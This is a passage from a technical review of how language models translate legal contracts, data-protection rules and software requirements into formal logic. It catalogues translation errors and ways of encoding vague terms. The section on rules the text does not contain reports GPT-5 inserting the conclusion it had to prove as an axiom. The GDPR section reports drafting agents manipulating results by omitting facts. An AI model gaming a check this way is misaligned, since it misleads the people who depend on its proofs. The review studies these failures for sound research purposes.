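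Like Horner and colleagues' success score, the totals are a poor guide to legal risk, because two missing keywords weigh as much as a missing condition. Symboleo's editor can flag a missing keyword, but the team checked everything by hand. They also tried two of the prompts on four other models. With everything included, these scored between 27 and 35 and GPT-4o scored 39 (lower is better), so the small Mistral 7B, at 30, did at least as well. All these models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer syntax errors. That would help less with missing conditions, which a beginner may not notice in a long specification.

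### Templates with restricted wording

A separate line of work at Ottawa avoids translating whole contracts. Many companies start from a standard template, so in *Towards Legal Contract Formalization with Controlled Natural Language Templates*, Meloche, Amyot and Mylopoulos (2023) have an expert formalize the template once. A contract writer then adds details in a controlled natural language, a small part of English with fixed patterns, and an ordinary program updates the specification.

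To find the patterns, they studied 109 short contracts from a public collection. Typical ones are "if" plus an event, "before" plus a date or event, and "within" a period "of" an event. The additions may only narrow the template. If the template obliges the seller to deliver the goods, the writer can add "within 2 weeks of payment", and the program changes

Happens(delivered)

into

HappensBefore(delivered, Date.add(payment, 2, weeks)).

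The same phrase always produces the same formula, even where a lawyer might disagree. Under this formula, a seller who delivers before the buyer has paid also meets the deadline. Errors in the template also carry over into the customized version. In the paper's first example, the expert-written obligation puts the buyer in the debtor's place, so the buyer owes the delivery in both versions. Later examples have the parties in the right order.

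*A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a web tool. The writer chooses or types permitted phrases, an editor checks the resulting Symboleo code, and a generator produces a smart contract in JavaScript. The tool doesn't use a language model. The team made nine versions of a contract for selling electricity between households and other small producers. The specifications had about 41 lines and the generated programs about 618. Additions to the contract changed between 2% and 8% of the program lines, sometimes in several files.

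The permitted phrases can describe only simple events in the active voice, without negation, "and" or subordinate clauses, so a writer could not add "unless the buyer has rejected the goods and returned them". Most of the generated specifications also needed some tidying by hand.

### Other contract languages

*Pacta sunt servanda* (Crafa, Laneve and Sartor, 2021) presents Stipula, a contract language designed around agreement, permissions, violations and obligations. A 2025 follow-up, *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts*, checks Stipula contracts by translating them. The Accord Project links the contract text to a data model and to logic in a language called Ergo. According to Parvizimosaed and colleagues, Ergo has a construct for obligations but not for powers. *zk-Agreements* (2025) uses the Accord Project's tools for confidential contracts.

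DeonLang, from the Italian company Deon, is closer to a structured form of English. In a recorded talk, Stanford CodeX's *Deon* (2025), Deon's chief executive, Daniele Parla, said that a language model translates clauses by following a rulebook. "Either party may terminate" becomes a statement that party P1 has the "option to terminate". Parla also used a text-similarity model to compare "The tenant must pay the rent" with "The tenant may pay the rent". Their similarity score was 0.97 in English and 0.71 in DeonLang.

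The lower score shows that DeonLang makes the difference between duty and permission easier for that model to detect, but it doesn't measure whether clauses are translated correctly, and Parla gave no figures for that. DeonLang has no solver yet, although the company is considering one. Parla also said that obligation, permission and prohibition, or combinations of them, cover all legal content. That leaves no separate category for powers, so a solver given only an "option to terminate" would need another rule to conclude that using the option ends the agreement.

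### From contract text straight to a program

Some researchers skip the specification and ask a model for the smart contract itself. Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 write programs for five contracts. Two lawyers helped model each contract as a Petri net, a diagram of the possible sequences of events, and the team modelled each program the same way. Their main measure, fitness, is

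fitness = |R ∩ Q| / |R|

where R is the set of sequences in the contract and Q the set in the program. A program that reproduces seven of ten sequences scores 0.7. A second measure, precision, falls when the program allows sequences that the contract does not.

All 20 programs had correct syntax, but their compliance with the contracts varied widely, and larger models generally did better. The team considers such programs useful as starter code under strict review. Even a program with a fitness of 1 could charge the wrong late fee, because the method handles numerical details through assumptions. In *On LLM-Assisted Generation of Smart Contracts from Business Processes*, Stiehle, Weytjens and Weber (2025) similarly found that the models they tested fell short of the perfect reliability that smart contracts need. They suggest building models into existing code generators.

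### Full translation or a template

A full translation can start from any contract, but someone has to find its mistakes, and reviewers miss them. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 translated four legal statements. The author judged the results and noticed three of the failures only while writing them up. With a template, an expert can concentrate on one specification and run the model checker on it before anyone signs, but the template covers only the contracts and changes its designers planned for.

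As a middle course, the model can write the rules using a vocabulary supplied to it. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), models translated a simplified health insurance policy into Prolog. When the prompt also listed the facts that any valid claim contains, such as the reason for a hospital stay, the programs written by GPT-4o and an OpenAI o1 model answered every test question correctly in every trial. Without the list, no model's programs did so consistently. The policy was short and self-contained, so the result may not hold for a contract with many cross-references.

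Some current work also has the model fill in a fixed form. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) simulates negotiations between a supplier and a customer, both played by language models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, chosen for its accuracy and speed, turns each agreement into constraints with a set structure. The simulation limits in advance what the parties can agree on, much as a template does.

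For the retailer, the choice depends mainly on how often it reuses a contract. If it buys from hundreds of suppliers on the same terms, an expert-written template is worth the effort. A one-off agreement with unusual remedies needs a full translation, which a lawyer then has to compare with the text clause by clause. Meloche and colleagues suggest exploring language models for free-form input, which could make templates less rigid. A model could reword a change such as "a fortnight after the money arrives" as one of the permitted phrases. The contract writer could then confirm "within 2 weeks of payment" in plain English, and the program would produce the formula.

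## Recognising the recurring errors

An incorrect formalisation often differs from a correct one by a single symbol or a missing rule, and a solver accepts both. Reviewers are more likely to notice the difference if they know the usual errors. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts the errors that models make on logic problems into mistranslations, omissions, fabrications and contradictions. Translating norms can introduce other errors, such as turning a permission into a duty.

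| Error | Wrong version of the refund rule | Sign in the formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exception | No clerk may issue a refund above 500 euros | Nothing corresponds to "unless" |
| Overbroad exception | Any colleague's approval lifts the ban | The exception leaves out whose approval counts, or for which refund |
| "Only if" read as "if" | Clerks may issue large refunds that a manager has approved | There is a permission but no ban |
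| "Or" turned into "and" | Where a manager or head office may approve, both have to | Alternatives sit in one rule, joined by commas |
| Permission turned into duty | Clerks must issue approved refunds | An [O] where the text has "may" or "unless" |
| Negation that covers too much | No refund unless it is both above 500 euros and approved | "Not" stands before a bracket that contains more than the exception |
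| Missing bearer | Nobody may issue a large refund without approval | No atom identifies who acts |
| Dropped deadline | The clerk must report at some point | "Eventually" without an end point |
| Procedural step made a condition | An approval doesn't count until the clerk has filed it | Paperwork appears among the conditions of a right or permission |
| Added assumption | Managers approve all refunds to regular customers | A rule has no sentence behind it |

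The effect of an error can depend on where it occurs. If "or" becomes "and" in an exception, the rule gets stricter, because people need two approvals instead of one. The same change in the condition of a duty makes the rule laxer. Horner and colleagues translated a telecoms clause on explaining priorities. If its condition used "and", a supplier would owe no explanation to a consumer who only asked for urgent treatment.

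### Four wrong versions of the refund rule

A clerk breaches the first sentence of the refund rule if

issued ∧ amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved

where "approved" means approved by a manager. Four of the errors change this condition as follows:

| Version | A clerk is in breach if |
|---|---|
| A. "Only if" read as "if" | Never, since the version only permits things |
| B. Permission turned into duty | The correct condition holds, or amount > 500 ∧ approved ∧ ¬issued |
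| C. Negation that covers too much | issued ∧ ¬(amount > 500 ∧ approved) |
| D. Overbroad exception | issued ∧ amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved_by_anyone |

Five cases are enough to tell them apart:

| What the clerk does | Correct | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues 20 euros without approval | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach (wrong) | No breach |
| Issues 800 euros with a manager's approval | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
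| Issues 800 euros without any approval | Breach | No breach (wrong) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Issues 800 euros that only another clerk approved | Breach | No breach (wrong) | Breach | Breach | No breach (wrong) |
| Declines to issue 800 euros that a manager approved | No breach | No breach | Breach (wrong) | No breach | No breach |

Most people would start by testing an approved and an unapproved refund of 800 euros, but these cases expose the error only in version A. Version B goes wrong only when a clerk declines an approved refund, for instance because the receipt looks forged, and few testers would think to try that.

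Versions B and C flag clerks who did nothing wrong, and those clerks will probably complain. Versions A and D miss clerks who broke the rule, so the error can go unnoticed until an audit. In the SMT-LIB translation, the duty to report depends on a breach of the ban, so version A also disables the second sentence of the rule.

### Errors that four checking agents passed

Nguyen and colleagues found errors of this kind in GDPR samples that had passed their automated review. In that review, a drafting agent revises its work until the average score from four verifying agents reaches a threshold. Each scenario ended in a yes-or-no question, and the program that computed the answer treated a fact as not established unless the drafting agent had listed it.

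Of the 400 samples that passed the threshold, human annotators picked 120 in which they had high confidence and saw little ambiguity. Six annotators with experience in AI and legal reasoning each sorted a separate share of these into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed the sorted cases.

In one case, a manufacturer called SteelForm hires an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators and decide who is fit for work. SteelForm's HR department also wants the underlying data, including anxiety scores and medication use, for staffing decisions. Article 9(2)(h) allows health professionals, or people working under their responsibility, to process such data for occupational medicine. The drafted rule covered the monitoring programme as a whole, so the HR department's use of the data was wrongly classed as lawful because the provider's was.

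In simplified form, and in the notation used for the refund rule, the error and a possible repair are:

```
drafted:   healthData(D), occupationalMedicine ⇒ [P] process(D)
repaired:  healthData(D), healthProfessional(C),
           usesFor(C, D, occupationalMedicine) ⇒ [P] process(C, D)
```

C is the organisation that uses the data. The repaired rule permits the provider's use but not the employer's, because the HR department is not a health professional and uses the data for staffing. SteelForm would need some other exception, such as the workers' explicit consent. The drafted rule has the same flaw as version D of the refund rule, since it keeps the exception but omits the limit on who may rely on it.

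The other case concerns the right to data portability in Article 20. Nina asks a company to give her the data it holds on her in a machine-readable format and to send it to a competitor. She meets the legal conditions, but the drafted rule adds one:

```
drafted:   identityVerified(X), dataOfRequester(X) ⇒ concernsRequester(X)
repaired:  dataOfRequester(X) ⇒ concernsRequester(X)
           portabilityRight(X), identityVerified(X) ⇒ [O] handOver(X)
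```

The right depends on concernsRequester(X). If the company hasn't finished checking Nina's identity, or the facts don't mention a check, the program concludes that she has no right. Legally, she has the right, and the check only affects when the company can safely release the data. The repair makes the check a condition of the duty to hand over the data instead. It would also need a duty to carry out the check, or the company could put off the request forever.

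The agents got the same article right in another scenario, in which a fitness app subscriber asks for her data and the company offers only screenshots and PDF summaries. Their rule had four conditions: a request, data about the requester, a basis in consent or contract, and automated processing. It did not mention identity checks, and it kept the existence of the right separate from the company's refusal to comply.

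Three of the verifying agents could pass the faulty rules without making a mistake. One checks whether the scenario is realistic and relevant, and another checks whether the rule is well formed. A third recomputes the answer from the rule and the facts, and the health-data rule as drafted does permit the HR department's use. Only the legal agent compares the rule with the law. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the agents' scores for these cases, so the legal agent may have missed the errors, or the other three may have outvoted it.

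The revision loop probably made the remaining errors harder to find. The drafting agent corrects whatever the verifying agents object to, so any errors left in the samples that pass are mainly ones those agents don't recognise. Agents also sometimes manipulated the result. For example, when the intended answer was "no", the agent could list no facts, so that nothing followed from the rule.

Some faulty drafts gave the right answer. One listed eight negative facts, such as "there is no research basis", although the law assumes each of them until someone shows otherwise. The answer was correct because the drafting agent had supplied all eight. In a real case, a missing fact would change the verdict, and the burden of proof would fall on the wrong party.

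The study can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because it doesn't report how many of the 120 cases were good or bad and the annotators didn't choose them at random. Each case went to only one annotator, so we don't know how often two would have agreed. The paper doesn't name the model. It does show that serious errors remained in samples that people had chosen for their clarity. Many of the errors were too permissive, such as weighing interests against each other where the law doesn't allow it.

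### Rules that the text does not contain

A formal version can also add terms that aren't in the text. Wang and colleagues describe a clause that obliges the parties to a non-disclosure agreement to return all materials on request. The question was whether the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The formal version contained permissions, return duties and survival clauses (terms that outlast the agreement) with no basis in the original clause. A solver treats these additions as part of the contract. If one of them let the recipient keep archive copies, Z3 would derive that the recipient may keep information.

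The prompt is partly responsible, because it told the models to write out the assumptions behind the contract as explicit formulas. Some assumptions are necessary. An agreement might cover information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and most lawyers would take that to include spoken information. By the study's strict standard, that conclusion follows only if someone adds the assumption that speech is a form of disclosure.

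People make such assumptions too. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the data by the strict standard, 89 statements changed from settled by the clause to unsettled, and only 18 changed the other way. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most disagreements were about whether the clause supported a statement or left it open. The study gives no separate rate for added assumptions. As a remedy, it proposes using a solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle an open question, so that a lawyer has to decide only on those.

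Kim and colleagues measured how often models added axioms when solving general logic problems. In one set-up, a model first translated the premises into formulas and then had to prove or disprove a conclusion without changing the formulas. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in one. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, GPT-5 had added the conclusion it was meant to prove. It tended to do this after an earlier proof attempt had failed.

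A program can catch such additions by comparing the formulas before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find because it made them while translating. In one problem from another part of the study, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model judging the translations missed the error.

Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating when the models wrote the formulas and the proof in one pass. The models mostly reported that they could not find a proof. The additions therefore depend on the set-up as well as the model. A company can avoid the kind of addition GPT-5 made by preventing the model that answers questions from editing the approved rules.

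### Errors in temporal logic

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. They checked all 450 formulas by hand and found about a quarter of them wrong. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83% correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 75%.

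Two short requirements about permissions account for roughly two fifths of the wrong formulas. One allows operators to override a control manually except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only five of its 30 translations were right. A typical wrong one, with the atoms spelled out, was

G((selected ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_permitted)

where X means "in the next state". If EMCON is active, the part before the arrow is false, which makes the whole implication true. The formula therefore permits the override in normal conditions and never forbids it, like version A of the refund rule. To express the ban, a formula has to start from the forbidden conditions:

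G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_permitted)

Under the other requirement, only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. Eight of the 30 translations were right. Many of the wrong ones covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

A much longer requirement describes retrying a failed call until one of several things happens, and all 30 translations of it were right. It states the order of events, whereas "allowed except" leaves the reader to infer that something is forbidden.

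Older models made more errors about time. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It found 98.5% of the atoms but got only 49 of the formulas right. Under one requirement, the system had to average two sensor readings "unless" it switched to a single sensor or the GPS signal returned. GPT-4o treated the absence of both events as a condition at the start, whereas in the reference formula the averaging continues until one of them occurs.

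The reference formula is arguably too strong as well. Under the standard meaning of "until" in temporal logic, one of the two events has to happen eventually, which isn't part of the requirement. A translator of norms has to make a similar choice, since "unless" can introduce an exception, as it does in the refund rule, or mark the point at which a duty ends.

Models still get numbers wrong. *ReasonSTL* (2026) examined 75 wrong translations by GPT-5.4 into signal temporal logic, which describes measured quantities over time, and found errors in numbers or units in 35% of them. The ASP version of the refund rule, for example, counts in cents, so a rule with "A > 500" would require approval for every refund above five euros. In 40% of the 75 translations, the model had invented a temporal operator, for example by treating "rises above" as an event when the text only set a threshold.

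A sentence can also have two readings, and a translation may keep only one. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested models on sentences about what several agents can achieve, separately or together. On ambiguous sentences, fine-tuned models most often merged the two readings into one formula or left one out. They also sometimes assigned a goal to the wrong group. If a policy required "two managers" to approve a refund, a model might likewise choose between joint and separate decisions without indicating that the policy allows both readings.

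### Errors that newer models still make

Syntax errors have become rare in some languages. Newcomb and Ochoa counted two in their 450 formulas. Wrong deontic labels also seem manageable with a good prompt, at least when a text uses "must" and "may" consistently, as in Horner and colleagues' study.

Exceptions and roles are still difficult, and repeated attempts often don't help. Every model that Newcomb and Ochoa tested, including GPT-5.2, failed at least one requirement on all five attempts. Seven of these eight failures were on the override and call requirements.

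*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* found similar difficulties in law. It applied its round trip through English to 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. For 26 rules, at least one model's two formulas still disagreed after every repair method was tried. Some of these rules needed a term that the supplied vocabulary lacked. In others, the models nested "and" and "or" differently, reversed an exception, or dropped the condition that determines which threshold applies. The last error would affect the refund rule if the limit were 500 euros for cash and 200 for gift cards. Some of the first translations may have been right, because the later steps can introduce the disagreement.

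Models make related errors when they apply rules in natural language. In one failure in *RuleWeaver*, the model found the right rule but reversed its exception and reached the opposite legal result. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested exceptions within exceptions, using an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 cases wrong, and it answered none of the seven correctly in ten further attempts at each. All seven errors were wrongful refusals.

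The team then changed the prompt to make the model consider each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 cases. A translation prompt that stresses exceptions could similarly produce overbroad exceptions in place of lost ones, though the study did not test translation.

By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. The study comes from Aethis, which sells a rule engine and cites this instability as a reason to use one. Still, the finding means that an error list for a model can go out of date within weeks. An approved formal version doesn't change when the model does, so the retailer needs to rerun its five test cases only when it edits the refund rule or has a model translate it again.

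## Dealing with vague terms

Suppose the refund rule told clerks to report an unapproved refund "promptly" instead of on the same day. A translator could keep every exception, role and condition and still not know what deadline to write, because the text doesn't specify how long "promptly" allows.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and delegated judgment

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls a term ambiguous if it has several separate meanings, and vague if it has one meaning with fuzzy limits. "Promptly" is vague because its meaning is familiar but there is no exact minute at which a report stops being prompt. The new rule is also ambiguous, because the time could start when the clerk issues the refund or when the clerk notices that the approval is missing. Asking the drafter which was meant would settle the ambiguity, but the drafter may have no answer to how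 many hours are too many.

Drafters also leave terms open on purpose, so that someone can judge each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts speed limits with bans on careless driving. A speed limit can be precise because speed is measurable, but the many kinds of careless driving share no measurable feature. General clauses such as "reasonable" leave the judgment to courts, and Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, count them among the main difficulties for AI in adjudication. Open wording also lets lawmakers who disagree vote for the same text, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, and it can be applied to events nobody foresaw. If the retailer chose "promptly" because a clerk alone in a busy shop needs more time than one at a quiet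 service desk, a fixed number of hours would not allow for that difference.

Legal philosophers call this property of words open texture. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces the term to a 1945 paper by the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, where judges have to use discretion.

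Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. In his counterexample, which Schauer (2008) discusses in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, a group wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but a ban meant to keep pedestrians safe may not cover it. In a 1951 English case, Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor, although the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle, partly because the law was meant to protect road surfaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the answer might differ if the question were whether vehicle tax was due on the coop.

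This limits the usual advice to reuse atoms. If the tyre rule and the tax rule share the atom vehicle(X), deciding that the coop is a vehicle under the tyre rule also makes it taxable. If each statute has its own atom and a separate rule links them, a lawyer can remove the link when the statutes' purposes differ.

### A choice that the formula doesn't record

One translator might write the new reporting duty in SMT-LIB like this:

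```
(declare-const hours_to_report Real)
(define-fun duty_broken () Bool
  (and ban_broken
       (not (and reported (<= hours_to_report 24.0)))))
```

Another might write 72 instead of 24. The verdicts differ only in the middle:

| Report filed after | 24-hour version | 72-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Compliance | Compliance |
| 30 hours | Breach | Compliance |
| 120 hours | Breach | Breach |

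Each verdict follows correctly from its formula, but neither formula records that the text uses the word "promptly" or that someone chose a number for it. A manager reading the result would think the 24-hour limit is as firm as the 500-euro limit, which is in the text. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that every encoding is an interpretation, and in this case the interpretation determines whether a clerk is disciplined.

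Checks designed to find translation errors don't help much. Both versions pass any test that uses only clear cases, such as 2 hours and 120 hours. If the model writes 24 hours every time, comparing several drafts or translating the formula into English and back won't reveal that it chose this number.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle it. People and institutions do this too, but courts and agencies give reasons, and others can appeal their decisions. A model resolves the same term for huge numbers of users, who tend to treat its output as final. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens or how much harm it does. Formalization makes one part of the problem worse, because a number chosen for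 a vague term is applied to every later case once the rule is approved, but it also makes the problem easier to fix, because a reviewer who knows to look for the number can find it.

### How much interpreters disagree

A study by He and colleagues used 56 rules from a constitution, or list of principles, that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, this happened in more than 85% of the conversations. One requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other concerns universal equality and protection against discrimination.

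These figures don't measure how many cases have two defensible answers, because a single dissenter out of five counts as disagreement, the models are fairly small, and some of the dissent must be error. But at least some of the disagreement was about interpretation. On the five most disputed rules, it generally fell when the team told all the models to interpret the rule the same way, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose.

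*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) studies product returns, which are closer to the retailer's situation. It contains 40 return requests whose outcome depends on unclear parts of Amazon's return policy, such as what counts as "unused", each paired with ten customer personalities. Four models acted as service agents and chose outcomes ranging from a full refund to a refusal. All four chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of the 400 scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%. Some of this disagreement is chance, because two runs of the same model agreed only 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Human annotators who saw only the requests and the policy also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible.

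He et al. propose rewriting a rule until interpreters agree on it. They had one model judge conversations under twelve methods of interpretation adapted from legal practice, while another reworded the rule to reduce disagreement. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the revised version required it not to "promote or condone" them. Average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

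Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the revised rule on torture does differ substantially from the original. The original creates a duty to speak against torture, while the revision only forbids speaking for it. A response that ignores a user's praise of torture therefore breaks the original rule but complies with the revision. Interpreters may also agree more on the revision because few ordinary conversations could break it. He et al. acknowledge that revisions can shift the meaning and that consistent interpretation does not guarantee what the rulemaker intended.

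Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim itself. If reasonable people read a principle differently, they argue, disagreement between models is a useful sign of it, and unanimity would be more troubling because it would suggest that only one reading exists. This objection is strong for a term like "humanity's benefit", but weak for a drafting slip such as a deadline that might start at either of two moments. Nobody gains from that ambiguity, so the retailer should rewrite that part of the rule.

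### Ways to encode "promptly"

| Option | What the formal version contains | Verdict after 30 hours | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to a person | An atom, reportedPromptly(R) | Whatever the person decides | Someone has to decide each case |
| Make the limit visible | A named limit of 24 hours, with a note on who chose it | Breach | Circumstances no longer count |
| Keep several readings | Any limit from 24 to 72 hours | Undecided | Cases in the middle still need a person |
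| Use past decisions | A limit or a list of factors taken from them | Depends on the decisions | There may be too few, or a skewed selection |
| Let a model judge | An atom that a model sets to true or false | May change between runs | The basis for the verdict is hard to check |

A vague term such as "promptly" can be left as an atom for a person to decide. The solver still checks the amount and the approval, so a manager has to judge promptness only when a clerk has issued an unapproved refund. In Prolog or ASP, though, a case that nobody has judged would count as a breach, just as a large refund with no recorded approval does, so the program needs a separate result for "not yet decided".

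The translator replaces the vague term with a named number, such as prompt_limit, and records next to it that the original word was "promptly". The reading can then be changed by editing one line. The program that drafts the formula can also prompt the user for the number. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot missing times ("soon", "later"), missing quantities and incomplete conditions in technical requirements, and to question the user before writing a temporal formula. A second stage looks for ambiguity. The system detected vagueness and ambiguity with an average accuracy of 90.9%.

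Asking is not enough if the answer then gets lost. In the paper's main example, signal x₂ has to decrease for 30 seconds if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2. The user explains that x₂ should decrease by 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

where the brackets give time windows in seconds. It requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the run, whenever x₁ crosses its limit. Both of the user's answers are gone. A retailer should therefore also show the person who chose the limit a few resulting verdicts, including one for a report after 30 hours.

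If nobody can clarify a vague term, a system can default to the strict reading. *ContextCov* (2026) turns written instructions for coding agents into automatic checks. Given "Use pnpm", a tool for installing software packages, it blocks three competing tools everywhere, though a human reader might take the instruction more narrowly. *ContextCov* accepts the false alarms because developers can override them. A clerk accused of reporting late usually can't override the accusation, so a strict reading does more harm in that case.

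**Several readings at once.** An SMT solver can do this by leaving the limit open within a range:

```
(declare-const prompt_limit Real)
(assert (and (>= prompt_limit 24.0) (<= prompt_limit 72.0)))
```

The reporting duty compares hours_to_report with prompt_limit. The user checks it with the same two queries as for an unrecorded approval, one for compliance and one for breach. A report after 120 hours is a breach under every reading. For a report after 30 hours, both queries return "sat", and a person decides the case. Someone still has to choose the limits of 24 and 72 hours, but it is easier to agree that 120 hours is too long than to agree on an exact limit. The number of undecided cases grows with each vague term in the rule.

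Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar method, without a solver, for moderating online content. A model applies several paraphrases of the policy to each case, and cases with inconsistent verdicts go back to the policy's writers. This detects a vague term only when paraphrasing changes the verdict. If the model treats "promptly", "without delay" and "quickly" all as 24 hours, it would never flag the 30-hour report.

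*Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ATRIE, a system that uses past Chinese court rulings to interpret vague terms. It finds rulings that mention the term, keeps those in which the court explains why the term applies or doesn't, and extracts the reasons. A model then writes an interpretation with an analysis, examples of where the term applies and where it doesn't, and criteria for the judge's discretion. The team tested 16 terms, including "dwelling", which matters because theft from a dwelling usually carries a heavier penalty. In one case, a man stole from a prostitute's home after paying for sex there. The court held that the home was not a dwelling because it was used for prostitution and not for family life.

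To measure the quality of an interpretation, the team had a model read the facts of new cases and predict whether the term applied. Qwen2.5-72B was right in 71.4% of cases with no interpretation, 72.1% with one by legal professionals and 75.0% with ATRIE's. The gain is modest, and always predicting that the term applied would score about 67%, because it did apply in about two thirds of the test cases. Two legal experts rated ATRIE's interpretations slightly higher overall than the professionals' (7.2 against 7.0 out of 10), but lower for accuracy (7.2 against 7.7).

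The rulings were also a skewed sample. Courts had accepted the term more than ten times as often as they had rejected it, probably because prosecutors bring mainly strong cases. The team corrected for this by using only some of the cases where courts had accepted it. A retailer's disciplinary files would be skewed too, since they contain the late reports that someone complained about and few of those that a manager let pass. The output of such a system is also still prose, which someone has to turn into a limit or a list of factors.

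**Asking models about ordinary meaning.** In a US insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model answered yes to some prompts and no to others, each time with a tidy explanation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examined whether the framing of such questions affects models' answers, and concluded that large-scale training on text does not prepare models to answer them. A 2026 overview, *Speaking of Language*, reports that the strongest models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones and agree with human judgments to some extent, but can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

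Better models may fix the sensitivity, but the question still rests on the assumption that "landscaping" has one correct boundary. Irrelevant facts can also influence the verdict. In the study of product returns, extraverted and neurotic customers got slightly more favourable results than agreeable ones. A model can usefully sort the reports and set out the arguments on each side, but the retailer shouldn't let it decide alone whom to discipline.

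### Whether verified law is still useful

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, argue that rules with open-textured terms can still be formalized. They propose a system in which a language model translates law into an extended version of Catala and a small, separate program, the kernel, checks the translation. For rules that leave no room for interpretation, such as the German rules for calculating deadlines, the kernel guarantees that the result follows from the formalized rules. For open terms, it checks only that the argument covers every required step in the right order and that each step follows from the ones before. A person can see where the system made a judgment, so a manager who disagreed that 30 hours was prompt could contest that one point.

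They also expect open terms to become more settled over time, and draw on the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent. Suppose a court has banned mopeds from the park because their speed endangers pedestrians, and held that this reason outweighs their recreational use. The same two reasons apply to a motorised scooter, so the earlier ranking settles the case. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide.

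Precedent settles many questions, but not always permanently. Horty's main example, which Heydari and Leowald cite, is whether a dredge is a "vessel". An appeals court considered the question settled by an earlier ruling on a similar platform and held that the dredge was not a vessel, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. A formal version based on the earlier ruling would have produced a valid proof of the wrong answer.

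A deeper objection is that such terms are meant to leave room for judgment. If the retailer wants managers to consider how busy the shop was, a growing list of binding precedents takes that freedom away from them. Heydari and Leowald answer that their system is meant to expose judgments, not to make them. That is true of an atom that a person fills in, but less true of the structural checks. One of their examples is the five-factor US test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because it affects commerce between states. One factor is whether the statute contains a clause tying the conduct to movement between states. If that factor supports the statute, the kernel reports an inconsistency, on the ground that the case should have ended at an earlier stage. The factor can therefore never count in the statute's favour within the test. This restriction is an interpretation of the case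 law, but the kernel enforces it as a formal rule.

### Verified law as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald also want to use the kernel to train the translating model. The model would write several drafts of each provision. A well-formed draft would get full marks if it passed a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples, and partial credit if it failed a check on its content. Any other draft would get nothing. Reinforcement learning would then make the better drafts more likely. Systems trained this way have done very well in mathematics, and they argue that a model can't exploit a reward that comes from a sound checker.

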